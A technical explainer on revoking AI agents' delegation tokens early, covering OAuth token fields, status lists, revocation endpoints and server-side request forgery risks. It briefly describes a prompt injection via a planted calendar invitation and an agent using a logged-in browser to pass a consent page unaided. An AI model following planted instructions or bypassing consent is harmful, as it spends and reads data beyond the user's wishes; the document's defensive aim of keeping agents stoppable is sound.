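# Revoking an AI agent's delegation token before it expires

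## Delegation tokens and the need to withdraw them early

A delegation token is a signed digital credential that authorises a named AI agent to act for a named person or organisation, within stated limits and until a stated time. An AI agent here is software that pursues a goal with little supervision and uses outside services to do it, for example by searching for flights and then paying for one. The token shows those services that a person has allowed this. Revoking the token withdraws that permission before the stated time. This is difficult because the token is already held by software the person may not control, and services may accept it without checking with anyone.

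Suppose Ana lets an agent read her calendar and spend up to 500 euros in total on bookings, until Friday at 18:00. On Wednesday at 10:00, she wants to stop it. The agent makes up to 10 calls a second, where a call is one request to one service.

### The parties and the path of one request

The usual roles come from OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting one application access a person's account at another. Before OAuth, people commonly gave applications their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists revocation among the problems with this practice, because an account owner could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too.

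Delegation involves four parties. Ana is the user, whom Hardt calls the resource owner. The agent is the client, which means the application that makes requests for her. The authorization server, also called the issuer, issues tokens and records which grants of permission are still in force. A resource server receives the agent's request and decides whether to accept the agent's token. Ana's agent deals with two resource servers, her calendar service and a booking service that takes payments. One authorization server can issue tokens for many resource servers, and different companies may run them.

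A request to read the calendar goes like this:

1. The agent sends Ana to the authorization server's web page to ask for permission.
2. Ana logs in there and approves the limits. The agent never sees her password, and receives a code that represents her approval.
3. The agent proves its own identity to the authorization server and trades the code for an access token.
4. The agent calls the calendar service and attaches the access token.
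5. The calendar service checks the token and, if it passes, returns the entries.

The first three steps happen once, while the last two happen on every call without needing Ana or the authorization server. Hardt puts the interaction between authorization server and resource server "beyond the scope" of the standard, so in 2012 OAuth did not specify how news of a revocation would get from one to the other.

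### Access tokens, refresh tokens and their contents

The access token is the credential that the agent sends with each request. Many authorization servers also issue a refresh token, which lasts longer. The agent uses it only to get a new access token from the authorization server when the old one expires, and never sends it to resource servers.

The authorization server can therefore cover the period until Friday with one long access token, or with a series of short ones that the agent renews using a refresh token. Each renewal gives the server a chance to refuse, but renewals add traffic. Cancelling the refresh token does not by itself stop the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard for cancelling tokens, warns that if a server cannot revoke access tokens, those already issued stay valid for a time after the refresh token is cancelled.

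An access token can be a reference or self-contained. A reference token is a random string that the resource server must ask the issuer to interpret, so the issuer can revoke it by changing its answer. A self-contained token holds the permission itself and a signature, which lets the resource server check it without contacting the issuer. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that revoking such a token immediately requires some further communication between the issuer and the resource server, for which no standard existed in 2013.

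Self-contained tokens are nevertheless common, particularly where different organisations run the authorization server and the resource server. That is likely to be the normal situation for an agent that books travel across several companies. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardised their contents in 2021. A JSON Web Token is a short signed text made up of named fields. Seven fields matter most for revocation:

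| Field | Name in the token | Content in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | `iss` | The authorization server |
| Subject | `sub` | Ana |
| Acting agent | `act` | Her booking agent |
| Audience | `aud` | The calendar service and the booking service |
| Scope | `scope` | Read the calendar; pay for bookings up to 500 euros |
| Expiry | `exp` | Friday, 18:00 |
| Token identifier | `jti` | A string unique to this token |

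Bertocci requires every token to include its issuer, subject, audience, expiry, time of issue, token identifier and client identifier. The token should also include the scope if the client requested one.

The `act` field comes from a separate standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, which uses it to separate delegation from impersonation. The calendar service cannot distinguish an agent that impersonates Ana from Ana herself, whereas an agent with delegated authority keeps its own identity and uses an access token that names both of them. Such a token is a delegation token in the full sense. This helps with revocation, because a service that can distinguish the agent from Ana can refuse the agent and go on serving her. The client identifier is a weaker substitute, since it may identify a whole product with many customers rather than Ana's agent in particular.

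There is not yet a settled way to name the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards provide `act` but no consistent way to represent delegated agents across different kinds of token. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard. An earlier draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed naming the specific agent in the request that the user approves, but it has expired.

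The format doesn't require a short lifetime, either. The time stamps in Bertocci's sample token are about 245 days apart, while one of the sample tokens from Jones and colleagues lasts 60 seconds. Both are illustrations rather than recommendations, but a designer could copy either lifetime and comply with the standards.

### What a valid signature proves

The authorization server signs a self-contained token with a private key, normally one that only it holds, and publishes the matching public key. Any resource server can use the public key to check that the issuer produced exactly these fields and that nobody has altered them since. Because the contents of a signed token are fixed, this check is good evidence of what was true when the token was issued, but not of anything that happened later. For the same reason, the token records the spending limit of 500 euros but not how much the agent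 has spent, so the booking service has to keep its own count.

Similarly, a bank clerk who recognises the signature on a power of attorney cannot tell from it whether the client cancelled the document yesterday.

Bertocci sets out the checks that a resource server must make. The token must be of the right type, come from the expected issuer, name this resource server in its audience, carry a valid signature and not have expired. (Servers may allow a few minutes' leeway on expiry because clocks disagree.) None of these checks tests whether the grant is still in force. They all give the same result at 10:01 on Wednesday as at 09:59, so a calendar service that keeps answering the agent is following the standard.

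The exposure window is the time between the decision to revoke and the moment the last resource server refuses the token. If Ana's agent holds a self-contained token that is valid until Friday, and the services make only the required checks, the window is 56 hours. At 10 calls a second, the agent could make 2,016,000 calls in that time.

### A delegation token that the user signs

Hardt's example of a client is a printing service that fetches a customer's photos. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to AI agents. It builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that adds user login through a service called the OpenID Provider.

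In the proposal, Ana first logs in to the provider and registers her agent there. The delegation then uses three tokens. Her ID token, which the provider signs, represents Ana, just as in an ordinary login. An Agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its capabilities and limitations. Ana signs the third, the delegation token, which links the other two by including a reference to each, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the token's contents). It can also carry the limits on the agent, a summary of its goal and addresses for logging what it does. A booking service that trusts the provider can then confirm who Ana is, which agent is calling, and that Ana knowingly authorised it.

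The proposal covers withdrawal only briefly, saying that the delegation token should state validity conditions, "such as expiration time or revocation endpoints". A revocation endpoint is the web address to which someone sends a request to cancel a token. Because of the "or", a token with an expiry time but no means of early cancellation would satisfy the text. For designers who choose a revocation endpoint, the proposal doesn't specify a format for the request, who may send it, or an identifier for what is to be cancelled.

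South and colleagues also do not describe how the booking service would learn that Ana had cancelled her grant. This seems the most serious of the gaps, because a revocation endpoint, as Lodderstedt and colleagues define it, accepts cancellations but does not report a token's status. Even if Ana's token included the endpoint's address, the booking service could not use it to check whether she had cancelled the grant.

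The appendices do not fill these gaps. In one use case, the credential of a web-browsing agent much like Ana's includes spending limits and a validity period. In another, an agent that gathers data inside an organisation has its delegation tokens replaced periodically to reduce the risk from stale credentials, but the appendices give no interval. The appendices also make it unclear who issues the token. In the main text the user signs it, but in the appendix on identifiers the OpenID Provider issues it. This matters a good deal for revocation, because a provider that issued the token could keep a record of it and mark it cancelled, whereas Ana might have the only record of a token she signed on her own device.

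South and colleagues come close to addressing the problem when they discuss letting an agent present its delegation token directly to a service and skip the full login flow. They object that this sacrifices guarantees about the token's freshness, but they do not define a test for freshness.

The later conference version, *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), moves the description of the three tokens to an appendix and leaves the wording on revocation unchanged. It also criticises OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser, for limiting users' ability to revoke access by keeping their logins as browser cookies. This problem is similar to the earlier one with shared passwords.

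The proposal is a framework rather than a specification, and both versions describe OpenID Connect's support for revocation as well tested, so it could be read as leaving the details to existing mechanisms. That reading is plausible if the provider issues the delegation token. It is less plausible if the user signs the token, because under the OAuth revocation standard, a client asks an authorization server to cancel a token that the server itself issued.

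Later work has mostly stayed with OAuth. Kasselman et al. (2026) use it as the framework for delegation in a draft on authentication and authorization for agents, and *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines several OAuth extensions for agents that act for users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper published nine months after the original proposal, still lists delegated authority among the long-term questions for highly autonomous agents.

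### Reasons to revoke early

The most ordinary reason to revoke a token early is that the task is finished. If the agent completes Ana's bookings on Tuesday, it doesn't need its token for the rest of the week, but anyone who obtains the token can still read her calendar. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a client cancels its own tokens when the user logs out or uninstalls the application, so that no grant remains without the user's knowledge.

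Ana may also change her mind. She might decide to book the trip herself, or feel uneasy about software reading her appointments. She can withdraw access without giving a reason, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. OAuth allows for this, and clients must be prepared to lose their tokens at any time.

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which means that anyone who holds one can use it without further proof of identity. A thief with a copy of Ana's token needs neither her password nor her agent, so switching the agent off does not stop the thief. Lodderstedt and colleagues say their standard is not generally meant to counter token theft. *Global Token Revocation*, a draft by Parecki (2026), addresses the aftermath of a security incident more directly by letting a security tool ask the authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and to make the user log in again before it issues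 new ones.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, is a problem more particular to AI agents. Ana's agent reads calendar entries, and in many calendars other people can create entries by sending an invitation. One of these could contain an instruction to make a booking that benefits the sender. The token is genuine, the agent is the one Ana chose, and the payment may fall within the limit. South and colleagues rightly argue that structured permissions hold even when someone has tricked the model, since the booking service can refuse anything outside them. This protection is valuable, but the attacker can still do whatever the permissions allow, which here includes spending up to 500 euros and reading the whole calendar.

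Finally, an agent can misbehave without an attacker. It may misunderstand an instruction or keep retrying a failed booking. From the booking service's side, this can look much like prompt injection, and Ana may have to stop the agent before she knows which it is.

The reason for withdrawing a token affects who should send the cancellation and how quickly it must take effect. When the task is finished or Ana has changed her mind, the agent can reasonably send the cancellation itself, and a ten-minute delay will usually do little harm. A thief will not send it, and an agent that is malfunctioning or following an attacker's instructions may not either, so the request has to come from Ana or from someone watching on her behalf. In those cases, a ten-minute delay allows up to 6,000 further calls.

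## What the token carries: identifiers, status references and URLs

To stop Ana's agent before Friday, someone has to tell the issuer to cancel the token, using the revocation endpoint. The calendar and booking services, which are resource servers, then read a separate status address to learn whether the token is still in force.

### Two addresses and where to put them

The issuer should publish the revocation endpoint in its metadata and write the status address into each token.

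In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues left clients to find the revocation endpoint in a server's documentation or by some automatic means. Jones, Sakimura and Bradley (2018), in *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Metadata*, standardised one such means, a document in which an authorization server lists its addresses and the features it supports. Software finds the document by inserting a fixed path into the issuer's identifier, which is the web address in the token's `iss` field. For an issuer at `https://auth.example`, the document is at `https://auth.example/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server` and might include these lines:

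```json
{
  "issuer": "https://auth.example",
  "jwks_uri": "https://auth.example/keys",
  "revocation_endpoint": "https://auth.example/revoke",
  "introspection_endpoint": "https://auth.example/introspect",
  "status_list_aggregation_endpoint": "https://auth.example/statuslists"
}
```

The `jwks_uri` line gives the location of the issuer's public keys, and the introspection endpoint returns information about single tokens. The last line, defined in a newer specification, points to a directory of the issuer's status lists. A status list is a signed, downloadable array of bits in which each token has its own position. Of these lines, only `issuer` is required, so anyone evaluating a system should check that it has a revocation endpoint.

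There is little point in putting the revocation endpoint's address in each token, because it is the same for every token from one issuer. Including it could also be risky, because a revocation request contains the token itself, and Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that a counterfeit endpoint could capture valid tokens. This might happen if software took the address from an unchecked source. The resource server normally has no use for the address, because their standard lets only the client that received a token revoke it.

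The status address belongs inside the token, covered by the issuer's signature, because it is specific to that token. An issuer may spread its tokens over several status lists, so the resource server needs to know which list to read and which position in it.

### What a revocation identifier can name

A revocation identifier specifies what to cancel. Bertocci's required fields include `jti`, which identifies a single token, but no identifier for the grant behind it. Two Internet-Drafts for AI agents add more identifiers. *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (Kumar, 2026), which expired in September, has separate identifiers for the token, the grant, the agent and the user. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) includes one for the task. The table shows what an operator could cancel in one step with each identifier, if the issuer supports it.

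| Identifier | Field | What one cancellation stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `jti` | One access token and any stolen copies of it | The agent, once it has a new token |
| Grant | `grnt` | Every token that comes from one approval by Ana | Other approvals she has given the same agent |
| Agent | `act` or `agt` | All work under that agent identifier, possibly for many users | Ana's other agents |
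| User | `sub` | Every agent acting for Ana | The same agents' work for other people |
| Task | `task_id` | Every token for one job | The agent's other jobs for Ana |

Cancelling by `jti` suits a leaked token, because it disables the thief's copy and lets the agent continue with a new one. It is a poor way to stop the agent. If Ana's issuer uses ten-minute access tokens, the agent will use 336 of them between Wednesday at 10:00 and Friday at 18:00, each with a different `jti`. Cancelling one stops the agent for at most ten minutes, unless the server also cancels the refresh token. Lodderstedt and colleagues permit the server to do that but do not require it, so the designer has to check what a particular server does.

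The grant is usually the better unit to revoke because it corresponds to the decision Ana made. In Kumar's draft, deleting a grant invalidates every active token under it and the refresh tokens.

An agent identifier may cover more than Ana expects. Kumar's sample agent is a travel booker that works "on behalf of users", so its identifier refers to the whole product rather than Ana's copy. Cancelling it would be right if an attacker had taken over the product, but not if Ana had merely changed her mind. If a calendar service instead matches on the user and refuses everything with Ana's `sub`, it may lock out Ana along with her agents.

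There is little support for revoking by task, although the task looks like a natural unit for agents. Singla's draft puts `task_id` in the token that the user signs and makes it compulsory for some classes of agent, but a revocation has to target an agent or a user. "Task complete" can only be given as the reason for that revocation. A designer can still make tasks separately revocable by creating one grant per task, so that Ana's trip has a separate grant from, say, her weekly grocery order.

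Singla also allows individual permissions to be withdrawn, so Ana could withdraw only the payment permission. Services must then reject any token that includes a withdrawn permission. Because Ana's agent uses one token for both payments and the calendar, it would also lose calendar access until it had a token without the payment permission.

In Singla's design, cancelling a token by its `jti` would achieve almost nothing. The agent signs its own short-lived tokens and attaches the user's signed grant to them. A service must refuse any token whose issuer and `jti` it has already seen, so an agent making 10 calls a second to one service would sign 10 new tokens a second. The draft therefore has no way to cancel a single token.

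Including an identifier in the token doesn't guarantee that anyone can cancel by it. Kumar's tokens identify the agent and the user, but the endpoints that the draft requires cancel only by grant or by token. To stop all of Ana's agents, an operator would have to list her grants and delete them one at a time. Conversely, an identifier that only the issuer uses can stay out of the token, because the issuer can look up the grant from the `jti` in its own records. The grant identifier needs to be in the token if resource servers will compare incoming tokens with notices about cancelled grants. (Biscuit and Macaroons, two token formats designed for passing authority along, have identifiers of their own, which matter once one agent delegates to another.)

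### The status claim in Ana's token

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a `status` claim, a field in a JSON Web Token that links the token to its place in a status list. OAuth access tokens are one example it gives. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the OAuth standards, has approved the draft, which is now with the editor who prepares the final text.

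The claim is a container that can hold references to different status mechanisms. For a status list it must hold two values, `uri` for the address of the list and `idx` for the token's position in it. Ana's complete token could look like this:

```jsonc
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",     // issuer, which leads to the metadata
  "sub": "user-ana-31",              // Ana
  "act": { "sub": "agent-7c2" },     // her own copy of the booking agent
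  "client_id": "tripbooker",         // the product, shared by many customers
  "aud": ["https://calendar.example", "https://booking.example"],
  "scope": "calendar:read bookings:pay:total_eur_500",
  "iat": 1796634000,                 // issued Monday 7 Dec 2026, 09:00 UTC
  "exp": 1797012000,                 // expires Friday 11 Dec 2026, 18:00 UTC
  "jti": "tok-9f41",                 // this token only
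  "grnt": "grant-58",                // everything Ana approved on Monday
  "task_id": "trip-lisbon",          // this trip only
  "status": {
    "status_list": {
      "uri": "https://auth.example/statuslists/7",  // which list to read
      "idx": 4812                                   // which position in it
    }
  }
}
```

A real token contains no comments, and the issuer encodes and signs the text. The scope strings are invented. `grnt` and `task_id` come from the two agent drafts, and an ordinary OAuth service would not recognise them. The token does not include a revocation endpoint, because anyone who needs one can find it through `iss`.

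To check the token, the booking service gets list 7 and reads the entry at position 4812. In a list with one bit per token, 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. When Ana cancels on Wednesday, the issuer changes that bit and publishes a newly signed list. The token doesn't change, and because its signature covers `idx`, the agent cannot change that value to point to a valid token's entry. However, a service that makes only the checks Bertocci requires ignores the status claim.

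The address and position together identify one token, so a status list, like `jti`, applies to individual tokens. To cancel a whole grant, the issuer has to know the position of every unexpired token under it and change each bit. It could instead give all the tokens from one grant the same position, so that a single bit would cancel them all. Looker and colleagues recommend against reusing positions, because services could compare them and work out that two tokens belong to the same person. That objection is weak for Ana, since `sub` already identifies her to both services, but stronger where the issuer gives each service a different `sub` to keep them from linking its users.

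They also recommend choosing positions at random or out of sequence, so that an outsider can't use the number 4812 to estimate how many tokens the issuer had given out before Ana's.

### The equivalent for verifiable credentials

A verifiable credential is a signed set of statements about a person or thing, in a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A digital driving licence is a typical example. South and colleagues propose it as an alternative way to package a delegation, so a designer may come across either format. Longley, Sporny and Steele (2025), in *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, define the corresponding reference, which is a finished W3C standard. In Ana's case it would be:

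```json
"credentialStatus": {
  "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
  "statusPurpose": "revocation",
  "statusListIndex": "4812",
  "statusListCredential": "https://auth.example/credentials/status/7"
}
```

The address and position have the same roles as `uri` and `idx`, but the position is text, not a number. The main addition is `statusPurpose`, which under this standard distinguishes "revocation", which is permanent, from "suspension", which can be lifted. A credential may include an entry for each, so Ana could pause her agent while she found out why it was retrying a booking. Looker and colleagues also support suspension, but as another possible value at the same position, so each token needs at least two bits.

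The two formats number the bits within each byte in opposite directions, so software that applies one format's rule to the other's list will read another token's status. Both specifications warn implementers about reading the wrong position, because a revoked token could then appear valid.

### The dangers of following an address in a token

A resource server that follows `uri` makes a network request to an address that came from outside, so an attacker who can set `uri` can choose where the server sends the request.

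Looker and colleagues require a service to validate a token before evaluating its status. If the token fails validation, the service must not fetch the status list unless its use case specifically calls for that. Suppose a thief forges a token in Ana's name, with a status address on the thief's own server, where the list shows every token as valid. The thief can't produce the issuer's signature, so the booking service will refuse the token if it checks the signature first. If it fetched the list first, it would contact the thief's server before discovering the forgery.

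Checking a signature requires a public key, and fetching that key can create the same problem. If a service builds the metadata address from the `iss` of an unverified token, it is following an address that an attacker may have written. It might then download the attacker's key and find that the forged signature matches it. The service should first compare `iss` with its own list of trusted issuers and stop if there is no match. Jones and colleagues also require the `issuer` value in the metadata to be identical to the identifier used to build the address. Without this check, an attacker could publish metadata that names a trusted issuer but lists the attacker's own endpoints and keys.

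A valid signature doesn't make the status address safe. The issuer may have been careless or hacked, or may let its customers supply their own status addresses. The booking service probably runs inside a company network, where it can reach databases and administrative pages that outsiders cannot. An address pointing to one of these would make the service send a request there on the attacker's behalf, an attack called server-side request forgery. Even if the attacker can't see the reply, the request can sometimes trigger an action, and response times can reveal which machines exist.

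Redirects make this harder to prevent. A web server may answer a request with another address to try, so a public address that passes every check can still send the service to an internal one. Looker and colleagues advise clients to follow redirects and warn about endless loops and denial of service, but their warning does not cover internal networks. A resource server should be stricter than the draft. It can repeat all its checks on each new address, or it can refuse redirects entirely, although this will break any status list whose host relies on them.

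A safe order of work for the booking service is:

1. Compare the token's `iss` with a configured list of trusted issuers.
2. Take the public key from that issuer's verified metadata, then check the signature, expiry and audience.
3. Compare `uri` with the addresses allowed for that issuer. The scheme, host and port must all match exactly, because `https://auth.example.thief.test` begins with the same characters as the genuine address.
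4. Fetch the list over HTTPS, and refuse any connection to a private network address.
5. Check that the list's signature comes from a key tied to the issuer, and that the `sub` inside the list equals the token's `uri`.

Comparing `sub` with `uri` prevents someone from substituting one genuine list for another. An attacker who controls both values can make them match, so the service also needs to check the key. Looker and colleagues let each deployment choose how to do this. They suggest using the token's signing key if the issuer also signs the list. If another organisation signs it, they suggest certificates from a shared certificate authority, with the signer's certificate marked for this purpose.

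The booking service can avoid following token-supplied addresses if the issuer offers the directory of status lists in its metadata. The service downloads every list in advance and uses `uri` only to look up a list it already has. When it meets an unfamiliar `uri`, it refreshes the directory and refuses the token if the `uri` is still missing. This seems the best arrangement for a service with a few large issuers, though the directory is optional and some issuers may omit it to conceal how many tokens they manage.

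### What the issuer learns from status requests

A status request can also reveal where the agent is working. If Ana's token had its own status list, the issuer would know from each download that somebody was checking her token, and might identify the booking service from the request's network address. Longley and colleagues give the example of a driving licence whose issuer could learn that it was being checked at a bar.

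Shared lists reduce this problem. The W3C standard sets a default minimum of 131,072 entries per list, so a download shows only that someone is interested in one entry among many. That protection depends on the issuer's honesty and on how many entries are in use. A dishonest issuer can create a separate list for each token, or add a different ending to the list's address in each token so that the tokens appear to share a list but have unique links. A resource server that handles many tokens can detect this by comparing the number of addresses with the number of tokens, but a small one that sees only Ana's token cannot.

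Caching the list and having a separate company host it both reduce what the issuer can see. Longley and colleagues also allow the holder of a credential to supply the signed list with it, so the service contacts nobody. This works well for a driving licence but is risky for an agent that someone is trying to stop, because the agent could keep presenting a list from before the cancellation until that list expired. The booking service can ignore the agent's copy and fetch a newer one, and it should do so for payments.

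An employer that issues tokens to its own agents may want a record of where they go. It can keep that record openly in its logs, without hiding a tracking code in the status address.

### When the user signs the token

All of this assumes that the issuer has a server that is always on. In the main proposal by South and colleagues, Ana signs the delegation token herself. Her phone may be off when the booking service checks the token, so someone else has to publish its status. The W3C standard lets the issuer of the status list differ from the issuer of the credential, and the service is expected to make sure it trusts both.

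Hosting the list involves two jobs that Ana can give to different parties. One is signing the list, which gives control over its contents. The other is storing the file and answering requests for it.

Ana could sign the list herself and use an ordinary file host to serve it. The host could not forge or remove a cancellation, because it has no access to her key. It could keep serving the old list after she published a new one, but only until the old list expired. With a one-hour expiry, that would give the agent at most another hour. However, Ana's phone would have to sign a new list every hour, even if nothing had changed. If the phone ran out of power overnight, the list would expire, and services that require a current list would refuse the agent until she signed another. Her list would also offer no privacy, since every real entry in it would be hers.

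The booking service may also object if Ana controls both the token and its status, because she could dispute a payment by producing a backdated list that shows the token as already cancelled. An independent host that records when each list arrived would make that harder.

The OpenID Provider, where Ana has already registered the agent, could receive her cancellation and publish it in a list shared among many users. This would also let the provider cancel her token without asking her, or fail to cancel it when she asked. But it already has comparable power over her login, so using it requires less new trust than bringing in another company would.

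Singla's draft uses a separate registry. Ana signs the grant with a key from her decentralized identifier (DID), which leads to a document listing her public keys and services. The DID document also names the registry that holds the status of her agents. If the agent's token includes a registry address, a service may rely on it only after looking up Ana's DID document independently and checking that the address has the same scheme, host and port as the registry named there. This prevents an agent from directing the service to a different registry that would report it as valid.

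For its two higher risk tiers, the draft requires a `did:web` DID, whose document is hosted on a website. Ana has no website, so she would need someone to host the document for her. Whoever controls that site could replace her keys or name a different registry, so she would have to trust the host as well as the registry. In the lowest tier, if the token doesn't include a registry address, the draft recommends the registry check but doesn't require it.

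User-signed tokens also complicate the booking service's list of trusted addresses, because every customer is now an issuer and anyone can sign a token that contains a dangerous address. The service can't realistically approve hosts one customer at a time. It would do better to accept status addresses only from a few providers or registries chosen in advance, and to reject user-signed tokens that point elsewhere. It also needs a way to confirm that Ana authorised the host to sign her list. The certificate arrangement that Looker and colleagues suggest suits companies better than private individuals, so a practical design might have Ana include a fingerprint of the host's public key in the token she signs.

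Most systems would be simpler if resource servers never received user-signed tokens. The provider can check Ana's signature once and then issue an ordinary access token with its own `status` claim, keeping her signed delegation as evidence of what she approved. The booking service then receives tokens from one known issuer. Ana has to rely on the provider to cancel the access token when she withdraws the delegation, so the provider must record which access tokens came from each delegation.

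## Sending a revocation request

The standard way to cancel a token is for the client that holds it to send it to the issuer's revocation endpoint. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed this method in 2013 for ordinary applications, and it works well when an application cancels a token it no longer needs. It is less suitable for Ana, because the client is the agent she wants to stop.

### The standard request

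Suppose the issuer gives Ana's agent ten-minute access tokens and a refresh token that lasts until Friday. To cancel the refresh token, the agent's software sends this request:

```http
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Basic dHJpcGJvb2tlcjpzM2NyZXQ=

token=rt-58-c81e&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

The last line contains two parameters. `token` is required and must hold the token itself, so knowing its `jti` is not enough. `token_type_hint` is optional and suggests which token type the server should search first. If the hint is wrong, the server must search its other token types, so the request still works but takes slightly longer.

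The `Authorization` line contains the client's identifier and secret, here `tripbooker` and `s3cret`, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. The request also contains a working token, so the endpoint must use HTTPS, which encrypts the whole exchange. If the same host also answers unencrypted requests, Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that it accept unencrypted revocation requests too, but not publish the address for them. That way, a token that a client sends unencrypted by mistake is still revoked.

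The server checks the client's credentials, then checks that it issued the token to that client. It refuses the request if either check fails. Some clients, such as phone apps, can't store a secret securely, so they send only their identifier. The risk is limited because the sender still needs the token, and a thief with a valid token can do more harm by using it than by revoking it.

### What the response means

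| Response | Meaning | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The server has cancelled the token, or the token was already invalid | Stop using the token |
| 503 | The server is temporarily unable to handle the request | Assume the token still exists and try again later |
| `unsupported_token_type` error | The server cannot cancel this type of token | Cancel the refresh token and let the access token expire |

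The server returns a 200 response for an invalid token because the token is already unusable and the client could do nothing useful with an error. If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the client can therefore safely send the same request again, and it will get a 200 even if the first attempt succeeded.

A 200 response is poor evidence that the server cancelled anything. Suppose a script drops the last character of Ana's refresh token while copying it. The server doesn't recognise the shortened string but still returns 200, and the real token continues to work. The issuer should log the grant behind each token it cancels, so that an operator can tell a real cancellation from a request that matched nothing.

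Even after the server has cancelled the right token, some machines may still accept it. The standard calls for immediate invalidation but acknowledges that the change may reach some servers later than others. MyFitnessPal's *Revoking Tokens*, a guide for companies that connect to the fitness app, warns that revoked tokens may still work briefly while the change reaches all its caches and data stores. That delay occurs within one company's systems, but Ana's booking service may belong to a different company and, if her access token is self-contained, may never check it with the issuer. Confirming that the agent has stopped therefore requires a separate test.

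A 503 response may include a `Retry-After` header with the expected wait time. The client should save the request and keep retrying, because stopping after a single 503 could leave Ana's agent running until Friday.

### Which tokens fall together

A server that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. If it supports both, it should also revoke every access token from the same grant when it revokes a refresh token. When it revokes an access token, it may also revoke the refresh token. The server's policy determines whether the grant itself ends.

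Products differ in which tokens a revocation request cancels. With Authlete, which provides components for authorization servers, and with MyFitnessPal, revoking either an access token or a refresh token also revokes the corresponding token. Broadcom's *OIDC token revocation design (full logout)* responds to a customer who found that after an access token was revoked, a user could get a new one by repeating an earlier request. In Broadcom's product, revoking the refresh token also revokes all the access tokens that came from it.

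With a server like Broadcom's, revoking only Ana's access token would achieve very little:

1. At 10:00:00 on Wednesday, Ana presses "stop", and the software sends the current access token to the revocation endpoint.
2. The server cancels that token and returns 200.
3. At 10:00:01, the calendar service checks the token's status and refuses the agent's next call.
4. The agent sends its refresh token to the issuer and receives a new access token.
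5. At 10:00:02, the agent is reading the calendar again.

An agent may try to replace a revoked access token without malicious intent. Client software commonly requests a new access token when one is refused, because the usual cause of refusal is expiry.

The software should revoke the refresh token first, because otherwise the agent could use it to obtain a new access token between the two requests. If the server doesn't revoke access tokens along with the refresh token, the software should send the current access token in a second revocation request.

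A server can also cancel too much. According to Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint*, its server cancels the token it receives, every other token the same client holds for the same user, and any stored record of the user's authorisation. This reliably stops Ana's booking agent. But if she has given the same product separate grants for Lisbon and a later trip, cancelling one would also cancel the other, which defeats the purpose of a grant for each task.

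If the stored authorisation is not deleted, the server may issue new tokens without asking Ana again the next time the agent sends her to the login page. An agent that controls her logged-in browser could go through that page by itself.

### When the client is the agent

Under the standard, the requester needs both the token and the client's credentials. Ana and her employer's security team have neither. */revoke*, the reference page for the revocation endpoint of Okta, a large identity company, also says that a client may revoke only its own tokens.

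This is less of an obstacle if the designer separates the AI model from the program around it. In OAuth the client is the whole application, so the surrounding program can hold the tokens, attach them to calls and keep them out of the model's input. A "stop" button can then make that program send the revocation request, whatever the model is doing. Any team that builds an agent should do this, because revocation then works even if the model malfunctions or is subject to a prompt injection, and the issuer doesn't have to add anything.

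Relying on the client to send the request doesn't work if an attacker controls the surrounding program, the company running it is uncooperative, or its servers are down. In those cases, someone other than the client must be able to reach the issuer. The standard allows for this by letting users withdraw grants by other means and letting the server cancel tokens in response to a threat.

| Route | Who uses it | What the request identifies | What it typically cancels |
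|---|---|---|---|
| Standard revocation | The client | One token | That token and possibly the rest of the grant |
| Account page | The user | One application | That application's access to the account |
| Administrator's console | The user's employer | One user | Login sessions and refresh tokens |
| Global Token Revocation | An identity provider or security tool | One user | All refresh tokens, and access tokens where possible |

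The account page is the most natural place for Ana to revoke access. Google's *Revoke ID tokens*, a guide for websites that use Google's login, describes a page where the user opens the list of third-party apps with access to the account, finds the app and selects "Remove Access". Google ties this consent to a client identifier, so if all Tripbooker customers' agents share one identifier, Ana can remove Tripbooker from her account but can't remove just one of its agents. An issuer that wants to let users remove individual agents should list each grant separately, with the agent's name, its limits and the date of approval.

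Ana can use the account page only if she notices the problem and can log in. If she uses the agent for work, an administrator can act for her. Okta's *Universal Logout revocations* shows that session cookies and refresh tokens are cleared when an administrator ends a user's session or when the user violates a risk policy. The second trigger can work without anyone stepping in. Both triggers clear only the cookies and tokens that Okta issued, because each connected application manages its own.

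### Cancelling all of a user's tokens

The Global Token Revocation draft, which lets a security tool cancel all of a user's tokens and force a new login, also accepts requests from her employer's identity provider, the service where staff log in before using other applications. The caller doesn't need to hold any of the tokens, because it sends an identifier for Ana:

```http
POST /global-token-revocation HTTP/1.1
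Host: auth.example
Content-Type: application/json
Authorization: Bearer (a signed statement from the identity provider)

{ "sub_id": { "format": "email", "email": "ana@company.example" } }
```

In version 06, from February 2026, Parecki requires the server to cancel refresh tokens and make the user log in again. An agent that doesn't know the user's password cannot complete that login on its own. The server should also cancel access tokens, but it may report success without doing so because self-contained tokens can be impractical to cancel.

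The success code is 204, and it means only that revocation has begun. The server can optionally send a notice when it has finished.

Auth0's version of Parecki's endpoint revokes session cookies and refresh tokens but not access tokens. Ana's agent would therefore stop within ten minutes if its access tokens lasted that long. If it instead held one self-contained token valid until Friday, it could continue until then, unless the services received notice of the cancellation some other way.

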